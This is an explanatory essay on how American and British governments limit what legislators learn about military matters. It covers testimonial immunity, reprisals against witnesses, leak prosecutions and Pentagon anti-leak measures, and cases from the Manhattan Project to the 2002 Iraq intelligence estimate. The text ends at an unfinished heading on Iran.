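The Department of Justice's *Testimonial Immunity Before Congress of the Former Counsel to the President* (2019) argues that Congress cannot compel the president's close advisers to testify. The department reasons that the president heads a branch equal to Congress, so Congress cannot summon the president, just as the president cannot summon a senator. Close advisers act as the president's "alter ego", so summoning them is much the same as summoning the president. Without immunity, the department argues, committees could use hearings to harass advisers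 and take up their time. It considers executive privilege too weak a protection because an adviser facing hostile questions might reveal a secret by accident, or might answer because repeated refusals would look bad on television.

Department heads do not have the immunity from testifying that the executive claims for White House advisers, since Congress creates their offices and the Senate approves their appointments. A committee can therefore summon the defense secretary but, in the executive's view, not the national security adviser, who coordinates war policy from the White House. This gives presidents a reason to move sensitive work to the White House. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush put Tom Ridge in charge of homeland security as a White House adviser, and Ridge declined to testify to a Senate committee. The Congressional Research Service lists his refusal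 as one reason Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, whose head would find it much harder to refuse.

Presidents have told their advisers not to testify before Congress, a practice the Justice Department traces to the 1940s. In 1948 John Steelman, an assistant to President Truman, returned two subpoenas from a House subcommittee with a note saying the president had told him not to appear. William Rehnquist developed the legal theory for such refusals in 1971, although he found the earliest practice inconclusive and sometimes inconsistent. A later Justice Department opinion, from July 2019, quotes Elijah Cummings, then chair of the House Oversight Committee, as replying that "Congress has never accepted the claim".

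Presidents have often let their advisers appear before Congress. Co-Equal counts at least seven national security advisers and ten White House counsels who have done so since Richard Nixon's presidency. Congress can also respond to a refusal by cutting funding. In 1981 Martin Anderson, President Ronald Reagan's policy director, declined to attend a budget hearing, and the House Appropriations Committee cut his office's entire budget. After negotiations with the Senate, the office received $2.5 million of the $2.9 million it had requested.

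Both judges who have ruled on the immunity rejected it. The House Judiciary Committee had subpoenaed Harriet Miers, a former White House counsel, about the dismissal of federal prosecutors under Bush. In 2008 Judge John Bates ruled that Miers had to appear but could claim privilege question by question.

The same committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019. McGahn had told investigators about Trump's alleged attempts to remove Robert Mueller, the special counsel investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. Trump ordered McGahn not to appear. In *Committee on the Judiciary of the U.S. House of Representatives v. McGahn*, Jackson (2019) followed Bates and found a "yawning gap" between an aide's right to withhold privileged information and a president's supposed power to keep the aide from appearing. The Justice Department had relied on nearly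 fifty years of its own opinions, but Jackson held that they were not legal precedents. The ruling did not decide which questions McGahn could refuse to answer.

Jackson seems right on this point. Privilege already protects an adviser's confidential advice, and a White House lawyer is no more likely to reveal a secret by accident than the director of the CIA, who testifies regularly. The argument about harassment is stronger, because dozens of committees can call witnesses and an adviser's time is limited. But a court could limit repeated summonses without excusing advisers from testifying altogether.

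Neither ruling settled the law, because one trial judge's decision does not bind another. An appeals panel held that the courts had no authority to decide the McGahn case, the full appeals court agreed to hear it again, and President Joe Biden's administration settled it in 2021. The executive had lost before the trial judge but still kept McGahn from testifying to Congress for the rest of Trump's first term. He testified behind closed doors in June 2021, more than two years after the subpoena.

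### Punishment afterwards

After an official has testified, the executive can still punish that official to deter others. In 1949, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled the Navy's planned giant aircraft carrier while the Air Force was buying long-range B-36 bombers. Navy officers complained to the House Armed Services Committee, and on 13 October Admiral Louis Denfeld, the Navy's senior officer, told the committee that he supported them.

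Two weeks later Truman removed Denfeld, who had been confirmed for a second term that summer. Francis Matthews, the civilian secretary of the Navy, had asked for the removal on the grounds that a military chief owed loyalty to his superiors. The committee called it a reprisal for testifying, but the removal stood. Matthews and the committee could both be right, since a president is entitled to senior officers he trusts, and Denfeld had lost that trust by answering the committee's questions.

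In February 2003, weeks before the invasion of Iraq, a senator asked General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, how many troops an occupation would need. Shinseki answered "several hundred thousand". Two days later the deputy defense secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, told another committee that such estimates were "wildly off the mark", and that it was hard to imagine needing more troops to keep the peace than to win the war. Shinseki retired in June at the normal end of a four-year term, though his departure is often wrongly described as a dismissal. The press had named a likely successor more than a year before he retired.

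The rebuke may have discouraged other officers from sharing their estimates, although nobody can count how many were withheld. In 2006 General John Abizaid, who then commanded American forces in the Middle East, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Shinseki had been right about the need for a larger force. Shinseki's candid warning to the same committee before the invasion had given legislators a chance to question the plan, but could not make them do so.

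### What protects a witness

The Senate Armed Services Committee tries to secure honest testimony by asking military nominees at confirmation hearings to promise to give their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's. Robert Gates, a former defense secretary quoted by Blankshain and colleagues, wrote that this promise often creates tension with the White House. It gives officers a respectable excuse for disagreeing with the president in public, but only in answer to a question. The Congressional Research Service says nominees' commitments to cooperate with Congress may not be binding.

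A law passed in August 1949, two months before Denfeld testified, allowed members of the Joint Chiefs to take recommendations about the Defense Department to Congress on their own initiative, provided they told the defense secretary first. Dwight Eisenhower later called this "legalized insubordination", but a version of the law is still in force. It does not protect chiefs from losing their jobs for speaking, as Denfeld did.

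Other laws protect ordinary employees. In 1909 President William Howard Taft ordered federal workers not to answer Congress except through the heads of their departments, which is close to what Hegseth ordered in 2025. Congress replied in 1912 with the Lloyd–La Follette Act, under which employees' right to give Congress information "may not be interfered with or denied". Later laws forbid reprisals against civilian whistleblowers and protect members of the armed forces who contact legislators.

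The 1912 act has no penalty, so Congress now adds one to its yearly spending laws, which forbid agencies to pay the salary of an official who stops, or tries to stop, an employee from communicating with Congress. Co-Equal describes a case from Trump's first term in which the Interior Department would not let two House committees interview career staff about the secretary's records of meetings with industry groups. The department relented after one committee warned that the officials responsible could lose their pay.

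The threat of losing their pay does not always deter officials from keeping information from Congress. In 2003 Thomas Scully, who ran the Medicare health programme, threatened to dismiss its chief actuary, Richard Foster, if Foster gave Congress estimates of what a new drug benefit would cost. Foster's estimates were well above the $400 billion that many members had set as a limit, and Congress passed the bill without seeing them. By the time the Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the government had unlawfully paid Scully's salary, the benefit was law and Scully had left for a private job. A 2004 opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel had taken the opposite view of the law.

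These protections also leave a large gap in ordinary oversight. Hegseth's memo covers people speaking "in their official capacity", so an engineer may still write to a senator as a private citizen to report wrongdoing. But most of what a committee needs is routine information, such as whether a missile is late and what the delay will cost, and few engineers will risk their careers to tell a senator that. Co-Equal lists drone pilots, intelligence analysts and budget analysts among the career officials who have testified to Congress. Under the memo, Pentagon staff like these need the central office's approval before they speak to Congress on the department's behalf.

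### How much testimony matters

An official's answer to a legislator can change how a government plans for war. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a senator who questioned him at a routine hearing that China might threaten Taiwan "in the next six years". Blankshain and colleagues describe how officials and analysts began to plan around the "Davidson window", and the Navy later set 2027 as the year by which it should be ready for a long war. In 2024 one of Davidson's successors had to explain that the date was never a deadline for an invasion.

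To find out who gets to testify, Blankshain and colleagues recorded every witness in the House Armed Services Committee's public transcripts for 1975–76, 1985–86, 1995–96 and 2001–16. The data cover more than 6,500 appearances, with someone who testified at three hearings counted three times.

| Years | Civilian officials | Military officers | From outside the federal government |
|---|---|---|---|
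| 1975–76 | 24% | 55% | 20% |
| 1985–86 | 35% | 31% | 34% |
| 1995–96 | 33% | 31% | 36% |
| 2003–04 | 33% | 47% | 19% |
| 2011–12 | 43% | 37% | 20% |
| 2015–16 | 38% | 38% | 23% |

The military share fell from 55% to 31% between the first two periods and rose to nearly half early in the Iraq war. Blankshain and colleagues call the balance remarkably stable despite growing hostility between the parties, which is a fair description of only the later years. The last column may matter most for oversight. In most of the years studied, around three quarters or more of the committee's witnesses worked for the federal government, and nearly all of those worked for the executive. An executive that controls its own employees' testimony therefore controls most of what this committee hears in public.

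The type of officer testifying also changed. Combatant commanders never appeared in 1975–76 but appeared 27 times in 2009–10. They usually plan for the next few years, while the service chiefs plan for the next twenty, so a committee that hears more from commanders may spend more on current problems. Blankshain and colleagues counted witnesses but did not analyse their testimony, so the data cannot show whether this happens. The data also cannot show how often an administration kept someone from testifying.

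Senior officers' views can also influence public opinion. In a study published in 2013, the political scientists Jim Golby, Peter Feaver and Kyle Dropp asked Americans whether they would support various uses of force abroad. They told some respondents, chosen at random, that senior military leaders supported the operation, and told others that the leaders opposed it. Military opposition lowered public support by seven percentage points, while endorsement raised it by three. Later experiments with nearly 12,000 interviews also found that opposition had the larger effect.

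If 53% of the public supports a war, a seven-point drop reduces support to 46%, less than a majority. Outside the experiments, voters would also hear from politicians and journalists, so the effect of one general's testimony might be smaller or fade quickly. Still, the experiments help explain why an administration would work harder to keep a doubtful general from testifying than to send an enthusiastic one.

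### Whose soldiers are they?

Military officers' influence makes them valuable witnesses, but it also worries people who care about civilian control of the armed forces. Generals can use a hearing to win money for a favourite weapon or to make a president's decision harder to carry out. Mark Esper, a defense secretary under Trump, proposed in his memoirs that combatant commanders should in most cases testify or meet congressional staff only when accompanied by a Pentagon civilian. He argued that this would confirm that civilians are in charge and also give Congress the civilian perspective.

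In 2021, Republicans on the House Armed Services Committee wanted two generals to say that they had disagreed with President Biden about leaving Afghanistan. Adam Smith, the committee's Democratic chairman, said a president deserves frank advice, which commanders cannot give if they will later have to repeat it in public. The Republicans asked anyway, and both generals said they had favoured keeping troops there. They also said that the president had heard them out and that they had then carried out his orders. The exchange embarrassed Biden but did not weaken his control of the military.

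The main reply to Esper is that members of Congress are also civilians and have their own powers over war and military spending, so an officer who answers their questions truthfully is respecting civilian control. Blankshain and colleagues accept this, and would rather have civilian officials take the political questions at the same hearing than have officers say less.

Having a civilian testify alongside the commander would be a better version of Esper's idea, because the committee could compare their answers and ask each about their disagreements. But if someone from the defense secretary's office sits in on all of the commander's private meetings with congressional staff, the commander will probably raise fewer doubts, and the staff may never learn which questions to ask at the hearing.

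## How are leaks suppressed, and what reaches legislators anyway?

An official who cannot speak freely to a committee can still secretly pass a document to a reporter or a legislator. Governments try to deter leaks by punishing leakers and by making it harder for reporters to reach officials.

### Punishing the leaker

The United States prosecutes leakers mainly under the Espionage Act of 1917 (American Constitution Society, 2017). The act covers much more than spying. A person can break it by disclosing information about the national defence with reason to believe that it could injure the United States or help a foreign country (Pozen, 2013, *The Leaky Leviathan*). The penalty is up to ten years in prison. Courts treat a document's classification as good evidence that disclosing it could do harm, and no court has accepted the defence that the document should never have been classified.

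The act has no exception for leaks that serve the public interest. Daniel Ellsberg, a defence analyst, stood trial in 1973 for copying the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. When his lawyer asked him why he had copied them, the prosecution objected that the question was irrelevant, and the judge agreed. If the engineer who worked on the interceptor missile were American and gave the decoy results to a newspaper, the engineer could not argue in defence that the minister had misled legislators about them. A judge could consider the engineer's motives only when choosing the sentence.

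Prosecutors brought two such cases in October 2026. The FBI arrested Ian Brinksman, a contractor accused of supplying secrets to someone who repeatedly published them online, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Government Contractor Arrested for Allegedly Leaking National Defense Information* (2026). The Straits Times' *US accuses government contractor of leaking classified info to girlfriend's Substack* (2026) reports that investigators compared database logs, badge swipes and phone records with articles that his girlfriend, a journalist, had published on at least five dates. Earlier that month, prosecutors charged James Comey, a former FBI director, over a ten-year-old New York Times story. His lawyers say he is innocent, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Former FBI director charged with leaking defense information* (2026). Trump dismissed Comey in 2017, and Comey has criticized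 him ever since. Because the law is so broad and prosecutors rarely use it, an administration has a great deal of choice about whom to charge.

Agencies can also punish leakers without a criminal trial. Millions of employees have signed secrecy agreements, which courts enforce. In 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take Frank Snepp's earnings from a memoir because the former CIA officer had published it without the agency's approval. The government did not argue that the book contained secrets. An agency can revoke a suspected leaker's clearance, which usually ends a career in intelligence. Courts hardly ever review these decisions.

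Reporters who publish leaks have much better protection than the officials who supply them. In the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing, and the government has never prosecuted a news organization to a verdict for printing a leaked secret. The government can still look for the source by demanding a reporter's testimony or phone records. The Justice Department did this in July 2026, after The New York Times described security weaknesses in the aircraft that Qatar had given Trump. CBS News' *Top military officials faced polygraphs over leaks of sensitive information* reports that a judge asked prosecutors why they had not tried other investigative steps first, and that the department later withdrew the subpoenas.

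### Why governments tolerate most leaks

Every modern president has condemned leaks, yet by 2013 the government had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaking to the press, eight of them under Barack Obama. Pozen thinks the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to identify and a trial might reveal more secrets, is incomplete because agencies report just a small fraction of leaks to the Justice Department and seldom use the milder penalties that need no trial.

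Pozen argues that senior officials tolerate leaks because they also pass information to reporters anonymously. A "plant" is a disclosure that the White House arranges but does not acknowledge. For example, unnamed officials told reporters about the CIA's drone strikes in Yemen and said that Yemen's government had consented. This let the Obama administration defend the strikes without confirming a secret programme or breaking any promise of silence it had made to Yemen. Officials also plant stories to see how people react to a possible policy, as the Los Angeles Times (2025) notes.

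A plant works best when readers cannot be sure that it is one, which is why Pozen writes that plants "need to be watered with leaks". Suppose that newspapers publish 100 stories based on anonymous officials, and that 40 are plants and 60 are real leaks. If the government punishes nobody, a reader who knows these figures will give any story a 40% chance of being a plant. If the government punishes the sources of 50 of the leaks, 40 of the 50 remaining stories, or 80%, are plants. Readers would soon treat anonymous stories as government announcements.

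Many disclosures fall between the two, and Pozen calls these "pleaks". For instance, an official might tell a reporter about a secret negotiation without asking the boss, but with good reason to think the boss would approve. To prosecute a pleak, someone would have to decide what the boss had wanted.

Legislators benefit from this tolerance too. Leaks act as fire alarms that require no effort from members of Congress. Pozen believes Congress has done so little about excessive classification partly because leaks release enough information to keep the system's critics fairly quiet.

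In *Creaky Leviathan*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar (2013) doubts that governments choose to let real leaks go unpunished. He points out that experienced observers can often identify a plant (a leak the government arranged itself) by asking whom it helps, so sparing real leakers does little to disguise plants. He puts more weight on the obstacles to punishing leakers, who would go to publishers abroad if prosecutors routinely demanded reporters' records. A president who pursues journalists also faces a political backlash. When the Justice Department seized the Associated Press's phone records over a 2012 story about an al-Qaeda bomb plot, newspapers criticized the seizure rather than the leak.

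The two explanations are compatible, and Sagar accepts Pozen's account of pleaks. But the withdrawn subpoenas of 2026 fit Sagar's argument better, because the administration wanted to find its leakers and still had to back down in court.

### Sagar's dilemma

Sagar's larger concern is who could judge whether a secret deserves to be kept. The executive cannot be trusted to judge its own secrets, and Sagar's *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* compares letting it do so to asking a suspect to provide the evidence. *Secrets and Leaks* (Sagar, 2013) argues that the obvious alternatives, judges and legislators, lack the necessary information and cannot reliably estimate the harm that disclosure would do.

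The remaining checks on secret programmes are leakers and the press. Sagar considers them the most effective because their disclosures push courts and Congress to act, according to Manosevitz's review *Secrets and Leaks*, published by the CIA. *A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014) counts nineteen reform bills introduced by members of Congress within six months after Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed the National Security Agency's mass collection of phone records in 2013. But voters did not elect Snowden or the editors who published the documents, and cannot remove them if they misjudge the danger.

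Sagar proposes judging leaks one at a time. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Politics* lists three of his conditions for a justified leak. The leak must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on clear and convincing evidence, and pose no disproportionate threat to public safety. The missile engineer could meet the second condition with the test reports. Meeting the first would depend on whether the minister had deceived parliament or merely been too optimistic. Leaking only the hit rate would come closer to meeting the third than leaking the whole file.

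American courts apply no such test when deciding whether a leaker is guilty. Benkler proposes a legal defence for leakers who expose serious government wrongdoing, which would let defendants address in court the question that Ellsberg was not allowed to answer. Sagar's objection would still apply, because judges and juries would have to weigh harms they are badly placed to assess.

### The Pentagon Papers and Senator Gravel

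Daniel Ellsberg took the Pentagon Papers to Congress before he took them to the newspapers. The study ran to about 7,000 pages and showed that several presidents had misled the public about the Vietnam War. In 1969 he began giving parts of it to J. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Fulbright asked the defense secretary for an official copy, but the secretary refused, and Fulbright did not publish what he already had. The New York Times began printing extracts in June 1971, and a court temporarily stopped it.

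Mike Gravel, a first-term senator from Alaska, had obtained a copy by then. On the night of 29 June he called a hearing of the subcommittee on public buildings, the only body he chaired, and read from the papers until he broke down in tears. He then put more than 4,000 pages into the subcommittee's record. The Supreme Court ruled in the newspapers' favour the next day.

Gravel relied on the Constitution's Speech or Debate Clause, which bars anyone outside Congress from holding members to account for what they say in its proceedings. A grand jury investigating the leak summoned one of his aides. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court held that the clause protected Gravel's conduct at the hearing and the aide's help with it, but not Gravel's arrangement with a private publisher to print the papers as a book.

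A member of Congress can therefore reveal a secret in a speech or a hearing without risking prison. Senator Jay Rockefeller could have read out his 2003 letter about warrantless surveillance on the Senate floor. But the clause does not stop the Senate from punishing its own members, and agencies may tell a committee less after it publishes secrets. Pozen notes that members have declined to use this protection or even threaten to use it. Ellsberg escaped conviction only because the judge dismissed the case in 1973, after learning that people working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist.

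### Clive Ponting and the Belgrano

In Britain, an official sent papers directly to Tam Dalyell, an opposition member of parliament who kept asking about the sinking of the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. A British submarine had sunk the ship during the Falklands War of 1982, killing 323 people. The government at first said that the cruiser had been closing in on the British fleet, but it had been sailing away for hours.

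Clive Ponting, a senior official at the Ministry of Defence, helped prepare the answers and came to believe that ministers meant to mislead parliament. In July 1984 he anonymously posted two documents to Dalyell. One contained advice that ministers should withhold information about the navy's rules of engagement from the House of Commons foreign affairs committee. Dalyell passed the documents to the committee's chair, a member of the governing party, who returned them to the ministry. The ministry traced them to Ponting.

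Prosecutors charged Ponting under the Official Secrets Act of 1911. The act allowed an official to give information to a person if the interest of the state made it a duty, and Ponting argued that a member of parliament was such a person. The judge told the jury that the interest of the state meant whatever the government of the day said it was. The jury still acquitted him on 11 February 1985.

The acquittal made little difference to the law, since juries give no reasons and their verdicts do not bind later courts. In 1989 parliament replaced the section Ponting had been tried under. The new law protected fewer kinds of information, but it dropped the words his defence had relied on and gave leakers no public-interest defence.

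### The lawful route to Congress

American intelligence employees can legally take some secrets to Congress. Under a 1998 law, an employee with an "urgent concern", such as a serious abuse or a false statement to Congress, can complain to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from inside it. The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether the complaint seems credible. If so, the agency head has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees. If not, the employee may still go to the committees, but must first tell the agency head and follow instructions on how to do so securely.

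Both routes therefore involve the agency head, even when the complaint is about the agency head or the president. In August 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Donald Trump had asked Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. The inspector general, Michael Atkinson, found the complaint credible and urgent. Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, did not forward it within seven days. The Office of Legal Counsel had advised that the law did not require him to, because the complaint concerned the president and not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

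Atkinson then told the intelligence committees that a complaint existed, but he could not tell them what was in it. The House committee issued a subpoena on that basis. After news reports revealed part of the story, the White House gave Congress the complaint in late September. Trump said there had been nothing wrong with the call. The House impeached him in December, and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020, Trump dismissed Atkinson, saying he had lost confidence in him.

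A later complaint took much longer to reach legislators. In February 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that Congress had still not seen a complaint that an intelligence employee made in May 2025 about Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence. It alleged that Gabbard had restricted access to an intelligence report for political reasons. The employee's lawyer accused Gabbard's office of delaying the security instructions needed to take the complaint to Congress.

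Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless and politically motivated, and the inspector general's office had not found the allegation against her credible. Gabbard said that nobody told her until December that her instructions were needed, and that the law set no deadline for giving them in such a case. Within days of the report, the inspector general showed the complaint to leading members of Congress. The allegation may well have been wrong, but if there is no deadline, a director can delay even a well-founded complaint about their own conduct.

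### The Pentagon's campaign against leaks

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has tried to stop leaks by restricting reporters and testing his own staff. According to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Pete Hegseth targets news outlets, leakers as defense secretary* (2025), a memo of 19 September 2025 required reporters to promise to get approval before releasing information gathered at the Pentagon, even if it was unclassified. Those who refused could lose their passes. An October revision let officials treat reporters who sought unauthorized information as security risks, and most of the Pentagon's regular reporters handed in their passes.

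The New York Times sued, and a judge found in March 2026 that the rules violated the freedom of the press, Blackburn (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court allows Pentagon to temporarily require escorts for journalists*. The Pentagon then closed the reporters' workspace and said that journalists would need an escort to enter the building. The same judge blocked much of the new policy in April, but an appeals court temporarily let the escort rule stand. A divided panel did so again in July, according to CBS News' *Appeals court keeps in place Pentagon's escort policy for reporters* (2026). The court heard the full appeal on 16 November. One judge suggested that the Pentagon had merely "dressed this wolf up in sheep's clothing", according to Dreid (2026), in *Media Escort Rule 'Wolf In Sheep's Clothing'*.

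Escorted reporters can still publish, but few officials will say anything unauthorized in front of an escort. The White House went further in September 2026 and barred more than 70 CNN, MS NOW and Politico journalists. KJZZ's *CNN, MS NOW and Politico prevail against White House* (2026) reports that a judge appointed by Trump blocked the ban in October. The administration had cited national security, but the judge concluded from Trump's statements that the president wanted more favourable coverage. The Justice Department said it would appeal.

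In October 2025, Hegseth's staff at the Pentagon planned to make everyone in his office and the Joint Staff sign a new secrecy agreement and face random lie-detector tests. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon plans widespread random polygraphs, NDAs to stanch leaks* (2025) noted that this would include many top officials, and the Press Freedom Tracker put the total at about 5,000 people. The agreement would cover all "non-public information", far more than just classified information. But federal law requires such agreements to state that they do not override an employee's right to report wrongdoing to Congress.

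In the summer of 2026, investigators tested several dozen people, including combatant commanders, after news reports that the Iran war was using up the most advanced munitions. The Jerusalem Post, citing The New York Times, reported that they had tested about 50 members of the Joint Staff. Senior officials routinely take such tests to keep their clearances, but officials told CBS News that testing so many at once was extremely rare. Very few people had known the munitions figures, and one source said there were fears that a foreign intelligence service might be involved. The Pentagon would not discuss the tests but said it took all leaks of classified information "extremely seriously". In July, Hegseth announced a joint task force with the Justice Department to find and prosecute leakers, saying that "leaked information risks lives".

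Lie detectors are a poor way to find one leaker in a large group. Salon's *Pete Hegseth's polygraph theater* (2026), an opinion piece, says they wrongly flag up to 20% of truthful people. At that rate, testing 50 people, including one leaker, would flag about ten innocent people. Even if the test also caught the leaker, only about one in eleven of the people flagged would be guilty.

Two of CBS News' sources said nobody failed the questions about leaking. If 40 truthful people each had a 20% chance of failing, the odds against all of them passing would be more than 7,000 to one, so either the real error rate was much lower or the examiners did not count doubtful results as failures. The tests seem to have identified no leaker, but they may have frightened people who were thinking of talking to a reporter or to Congress.

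Jason Crow, a Democrat on the House Armed Services and Intelligence committees, called the leak inquiry part of "an effort to create fear". He said he supported protecting secrets, but complained that the Pentagon had told lawmakers nothing about it, according to CBS News' *Rep. Jason Crow says Congress hasn't been briefed on Hegseth leak investigation*. Federal law requires the defense secretary to give Congress information about the department's use of lie detectors. Crow and his colleagues had instead learned about the tests from news reports based on anonymous accounts from officials.

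## What happened when wars were run on restricted information?

Legislators often learn about a war from the news, as Jason Crow did about the Pentagon's lie-detector tests, and by then they may already have voted to fund the war. Better information would not always have changed their votes.

### Seven legislators and the atomic bomb

In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who chaired a committee investigating waste in war production, asked about a huge, unexplained plant in Washington state. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of a secret project whose purpose very few people knew. Truman dropped the inquiry. The plant would make plutonium for the Manhattan Project, the programme to build an atomic bomb. Truman got a full briefing only in April 1945, after he became president.

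By 1943 the executive believed that an atomic bomb could probably be built and that Germany might build one first. The Army paid for the work out of general funds until the project became too expensive to hide there. In February 1944 Stimson, General George Marshall and the government's chief scientific organizer, Vannevar Bush, met three House leaders. One of the three, Republican Joseph Martin, later recalled that the visitors described the weapon, warned about Germany and asked for another $1.6 billion. The leaders agreed to pass the money inside the Army's budget without explaining it. Four senators agreed to do the same in June.

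All but a few members of Congress voted to fund the atomic bomb without knowing about it. Albert Engel, a Republican on the House Appropriations Committee, kept asking what the money was for, and in May 1945 the Army let him and four colleagues tour the plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Most members learned of the project, which had cost about $2 billion, on 6 August, when Truman announced that the United States had bombed Hiroshima.

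The Manhattan Project is the strongest case for secrecy. A public debate would have revealed to Germany that the Americans thought a bomb was feasible, and the leaders who approved the money came from both parties. The weapon also worked, so nobody could accuse Congress of paying for a failure. But Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, worked inside the project, and Moscow knew far more about the bomb than most of the legislators who paid for it.

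The seven leaders had also agreed to the project so that the United States could build a bomb before Germany did. In late 1944, captured documents showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but no procedure required Stimson to ask the leaders whether the project should continue. They had no formal say in how the weapon would be used, either.

Congress did not want to fund the next bombs that way. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint congressional committee and required the new Atomic Energy Commission to keep it "fully and currently informed". A permanent committee could build expertise and ask again when the facts changed, which a few busy leaders could not do in one meeting.

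### The Tonkin Gulf

On 2 August 1964 North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked an American destroyer, the *Maddox*, in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two nights later the *Maddox* and a second ship reported another attack. Within hours the commander on the scene, Captain John Herrick, cabled that bad weather and an overeager sonar operator might explain many of the reports, and recommended a complete evaluation before any further action. But intercepted North Vietnamese messages seemed to confirm the attack, and President Lyndon Johnson ordered air strikes that night.

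Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told two Senate committees on 6 August that the second attack had taken place. Senator Wayne Morse, tipped off by someone at the Pentagon, asked about South Vietnamese raids on the North's coast. McNamara answered that the Navy had played no part in any such raids and had not known about them. But the raids were part of a covert American programme, and Herrick knew about them.

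The next day Congress authorized the president to take "all necessary measures" to repel attacks on American forces and prevent further aggression. The House voted 416 to 0 and the Senate 88 to 2. Officials had drafted a similar resolution months earlier and were waiting for an occasion to use it. For years, Johnson and his advisers relied on the vote as authority for a war that most members had not thought they were approving.

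J. William Fulbright, who had steered the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution through the Senate, obtained the messages sent by the American ships and, at a hearing in February 1968, reopened the question of whether North Vietnam had attacked them on 4 August 1964. Congress repealed the resolution in January 1971. The fullest account came out only in 2005, when the National Security Agency released a study by one of its historians, Robert Hanyok. He concluded that no attack had happened on 4 August, that the North Vietnamese boats had spent the night salvaging vessels damaged two days before, and that analysts had left most of the contrary intercepts out of their reports.

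Hanyok thought the analysts were covering up an honest mistake, which means they misled Johnson as well as Congress. But Johnson's administration knew about Herrick's doubts and the covert raids, and a committee with a week to read the cables would probably have found both.

### The Joint Chiefs and the secret raids on Cambodia

H. R. McMaster, an Army officer, studied the next twelve months in *Dereliction of Duty* (1997). Johnson wanted to escalate in Vietnam without endangering his domestic programmes or his election, and McNamara favoured slowly increasing the pressure on North Vietnam. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted this gradual approach would work, and war games in 1964 suggested that bombing would not break the North's will. In July 1965 General Wallace Greene, the head of the Marines, told Johnson the war would take five years and 500,000 troops.

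Six days later Johnson announced he was raising the American force in Vietnam from 75,000 to 125,000, and said he would send more if needed. About 184,000 were there by the end of the year. McMaster argues that Johnson and McNamara misled Congress about the scale of the war, and that the chiefs helped by keeping their own estimates from legislators. Rivalry between the services made this easier, because the chiefs could seldom agree on an alternative.

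Other historians dispute how much this silence mattered. The chiefs were hardly silent inside the Pentagon, where they had repeatedly pressed McNamara for heavier bombing. A bigger war might also have failed. In *Masters of War* (1996), Robert Buzzanco argued that senior officers understood how poor the prospects were and manoeuvred to leave civilians with the blame. Fredrik Logevall's *Choosing War* (1999) makes it harder to blame a lack of information, because leading senators already had grave doubts about Vietnam. Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, privately told Johnson of his doubts in 1964, but he and most of his colleagues went along in public.

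In August 1967, a Senate subcommittee finally questioned the Joint Chiefs at length, and the chiefs openly disagreed with McNamara. Learning more about military opinion made these senators more hawkish. They sided with the chiefs and called for heavier bombing.

Richard Nixon's administration went beyond withholding opinions and falsified even the Pentagon's classified records. From March 1969 to May 1970, B-52 bombers flew more than 3,800 sorties against North Vietnamese bases in Cambodia, which was officially neutral. Crews took off with targets in South Vietnam. Radar controllers on the ground then directed them to the real targets in Cambodia, reported that the planes had bombed the original ones, and burned the paperwork.

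Nixon's aides told a few sympathetic legislators, including Richard Russell and John Stennis, about the bombing of Cambodia. Their main argument for secrecy was that Cambodia's ruler, Norodom Sihanouk, was tolerating the raids and would have to protest if Washington admitted to them. The North Vietnamese troops being bombed obviously knew about the raids already. Sihanouk's position was a real diplomatic reason for secrecy, but it doesn't explain why the Pentagon gave senators false figures in 1973, three years after he lost power.

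In May 1969 the New York Times reported raids on Cambodia, and the Nixon administration responded by tapping officials' and reporters' telephones. The falsified records became public in 1973, after a former radar officer, Major Hal Knight, wrote to a senator and then testified. That summer Congress cut off money for bombing in Indochina from 15 August, and in November it passed the War Powers Resolution over Nixon's veto to limit wars fought without its consent. The secret raids were only one cause of these measures, since most Americans wanted to leave Vietnam by then and Watergate had weakened Nixon. In 1974 the House Judiciary Committee rejected an article of impeachment over Cambodia by 26 votes to 12.

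### The estimate that few senators read

In September 2002, as President George W. Bush sought authority to invade Iraq, Democrats on the Senate Intelligence Committee discovered that nobody had ordered a National Intelligence Estimate, the intelligence agencies' joint judgement on a question. The committee asked for one, and the agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They delivered some ninety classified pages on 1 October, ten days before the Senate voted.

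The estimate stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It also recorded that the State Department's intelligence bureau did not think the evidence showed a nuclear programme under way, and that Energy Department experts thought the aluminium tubes cited as proof were probably for rockets. A public version released on 4 October left out the State Department's dissent and many of the phrases that marked claims as judgements.

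Legislators could read the full estimate in secure rooms. The Washington Post, citing congressional aides, reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. More senators than that have since said they read it, so the number is uncertain, but nobody disputes that most did not. Few had aides with the clearances to read it for them. Bob Graham, the committee's chairman, read it, urged others to do the same, and voted against the war. Some who had read it voted in favour. Congress gave Bush the authority by 296 to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate.

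American inspectors found no stockpiles after the invasion, and in July 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that the evidence had not supported most of the estimate's main judgements. Congress reorganized the intelligence agencies that December. In this case the executive had given Congress the doubts along with the claims, but the doubts were in the dissents and the body of the document, which were the easiest parts for a busy senator to skip.

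### Iran: the first votes and the March memo

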